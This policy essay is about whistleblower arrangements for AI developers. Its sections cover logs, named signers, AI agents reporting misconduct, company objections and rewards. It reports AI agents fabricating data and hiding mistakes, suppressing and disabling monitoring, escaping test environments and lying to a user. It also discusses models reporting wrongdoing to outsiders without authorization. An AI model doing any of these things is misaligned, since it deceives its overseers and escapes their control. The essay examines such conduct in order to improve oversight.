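This condition makes sense, since a casual remark is not enough to support a finding. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But an employee who told Apollo about a suppressed test would depend on OpenAI to confirm it or on Apollo to find the record itself. She would do much better to tell Apollo where the record is. Wang has said she worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell evaluators what is going on, and nobody has published evidence either way.

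### When AI systems run the research

An insider can report a bad result only if a person saw it. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. The figure is approximate because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

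None of these figures measures how many people looked at the raw results, since a supervisor could read every run or only the summary. OpenAI's figure implies that nobody intervened in nearly half of those longer tasks, and in some of these a person may have seen only the finished product. Checking the product is hard. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished research papers, and the papers' own authors rejected both results. Those authors had already done the work and knew what a good answer looked like, an advantage that a supervisor reviewing a new result lacks.

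If *n* people see a bad result and each has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five people each have a one-in-ten chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. If AI agents do the work of four of them, it falls to 10 percent. The first number is too high for a real team, whose members share a manager and influence one another. But the formula also leaves out the disadvantages of being a lone witness. Nobody can back up her account, and she can't stay anonymous, because the company knows who had access. She may also have designed the study and be the person most embarrassed by its failure.

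A whistleblower program can't expose a false result that an AI agent produced and nobody at the company noticed. The *Times* reported that, in some of the incidents it described, OpenAI's systems had hidden mistakes and made up data. If an agent invented 20 test runs and nobody opened them, the published figure would contain fabricated data, but there would be no guilty employee and no witness.

#### Logs

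AI agents can leave fuller records than people do, because software can store every command and output. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported on October 29 that when it replayed the events of July, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company's systems at the time had missed that evidence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

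A log is also useless as evidence if the agent can change it. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the logs where neither the agents nor the research team can edit them. It could also calculate a *hash* of each log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with an outside body on the day of the test. The outside body could not read the log from the hash, but if the company later produced the log with the failed runs missing, its hash would no longer match the deposited one.

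#### A named person

A developer could also require a named employee to sign each published safety result and state which raw outputs they had read. In the example of the crashed monitor, 40 of the 200 runs were bad, so an employee who opened ten runs at random would find at least one crash about nine times in ten. Reading even a few outputs would therefore make it likely that someone knew about the error.

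The signature also gives the signer something definite to report. Trevor Murray's duty to certify his research at UBS turned the trading desk's pressure on him into a legal matter. An AI researcher whose manager told her to sign for runs she hadn't read would be in a similar position if a law required the signature. But a company could pick a junior employee to take the blame, and someone who signs 40 results a week will stop reading them. A rule could address both risks by requiring that the signer have the authority to stop publication and that the number of runs she read be published.

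### Could an AI model make the report?

AI agents will see many results that no person sees, so they could be sources of tips. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. In one staged test, the model was working for a drug company when it found plans to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and it tried to email the FDA and the inspector general of the FDA's parent department. The testers had given it an email tool and instructions to act boldly on its values. Anthropic had not designed this behavior, and warned that it could lead to mistaken reports if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

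Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied the behavior more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using staged misconduct and models from several developers. The rate of reporting varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the instructions urged the model to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex or when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. The scenarios were invented, but the results suggest a serious weakness. The company that writes an agent's instructions can largely decide whether the agent will report anything, and a company that wanted to hide a result would choose instructions that make reporting less likely.

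Supporters of letting AI models report misconduct can point out that a model has no salary or career to lose, so the usual threats don't work on it. If models do most of the research and can't report, outsiders may lose their only source of tips about it. Opponents can point to the number of false reports. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported misconduct in one of every 10,000, they would make 1,000 false reports a day, while the SEC receives about 70 whistleblower tips a day from people. Someone could also plant forged documents where a rival's AI agent would find and report them, and a model often can't tell a real fraud from a test.

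Anthropic's published principles for Claude, from January 2026, say that such reporting could be right in principle after other options have failed. For now, though, they tell the model to basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorization, because its judgment is not good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The model should raise its concerns with the people it works for. This rule is defensible for a company's bookkeeping agent, but it helps much less with safety research at the developer itself, where the people the model would tell may be the ones who dropped the result.

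OpenAI's own disclosures are also direct evidence against treating a model as an independent witness. According to The Hans India, the company has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. A developer can also retrain a model that reports too much.

A narrower arrangement would avoid most of these problems. A developer could have its AI agents flag suspicious results, along with the run's ID, to an outside evaluator under contract. A person there would read the log and decide what to do, so nobody would have to trust the model's judgment.

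### Objections from the companies' side

Trade secrets are the companies' most concrete objection, because a competitor could save months of work by learning how a leading model is built. Anthropic now gives METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but tells its employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, which it considers at high risk of leaking. In many cases an insider doesn't need to reveal any of this. The number of escape attempts that the monitor missed is not a design secret, and federal trade-secrets law already protects insiders who confidentially report a suspected violation to a government official. Reporting is harder when the safety question concerns the architecture itself, as in the case Balesni considered. That report would have to go to a recipient that can keep it secret, as the NRC does when it reviews a reactor vendor's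 confidential designs.

Tips could also help spies and criminals. An engineer who emails the government the full transcript of a test on biological weapons creates another copy of dangerous information. Companies have reason to worry about espionage, since Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national was arrested in the weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. But keeping everything inside the company also carries risk. Independent researchers told the *Times* that they had found security flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. A first report needs only the name of the test, its date and where the company keeps the log. The regulator can then collect the log by a secure route or read it on the company's premises.

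Safety researchers may also raise mistaken alarms, since many of them took the job because they were already worried. Balesni has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, and a critic could reasonably expect someone with that view to see danger in an ordinary disagreement. But his view on extinction has no bearing on whether a second test took place, which an investigator can check in a day. Reports that a model is dangerous are much more likely to be wrong than reports that a published number is false. That is a reason for the recipient to treat the two differently, and to keep both confidential until somebody has checked them.

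The strongest of these objections is that regulators lack technical staff. California's attorney general has lawyers and can issue subpoenas, but he has no team of inspectors who read training logs. His office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office. An insider could make such a subpoena far more precise by naming the internal list of incidents and the person who keeps it, but the office would still need someone who could understand the list. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, employs people who could do this, but it is not a regulator.

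A state could instead hire outside experts, as the NRC did when it relied on Sandia's analysts to assess the strength of containment buildings. But few such experts exist, and they know one another. METR, which investigated OpenAI, has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker. A company could easily challenge a finding that depended on his reading of a log, however skilled he may be. The state would do better to have two separate teams read the same log.

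### The case for rewards

Rewards appear to bring out more and better tips about financial fraud, and AI insiders have unusually large sums to lose. Under the inequality in Leder-Luis's model, the SEC's formula would fit them badly. If a researcher has a 40 percent chance of winning 30 percent of California's $1 million maximum penalty for a single violation, her expected award is $120,000. To match the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly risked, the award would have to be about $5 million at the same odds, five times the whole penalty.

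A program for AI insiders would therefore need to pay fixed awards, scaled to the importance of the false claim, from a fund that perhaps draws on a fee charged to the largest developers. Fixed awards would also remove the incentive to delay that the SEC formula creates. A researcher would earn as much for exposing a false test result in the week before a model's release as a year later, and the program could pay her more for reporting earlier.

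There are good arguments against paying people to report. Many safety researchers already feel a duty to speak, and a small payment might make some of them less willing to, as Feldman and Lobel found in their survey experiment. Large payments could lead companies to show safety test results to fewer people, which would further reduce the number of witnesses. A company could also more easily dismiss a warning from someone who stood to make $5 million from it.

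The last argument is strongest for disputes over method, where the witness's judgment is most of the evidence, and weakest for suppressed results and fabricated data, where investigators can settle the matter from the log whatever she hoped to earn. A program could therefore pay only for reports that a record confirms, and offer other whistleblowers protection and help with legal costs. Wang and her colleagues would probably have received nothing under such a rule, since they had not reported a false result. Clear rules on talking to evaluators would have helped them more.
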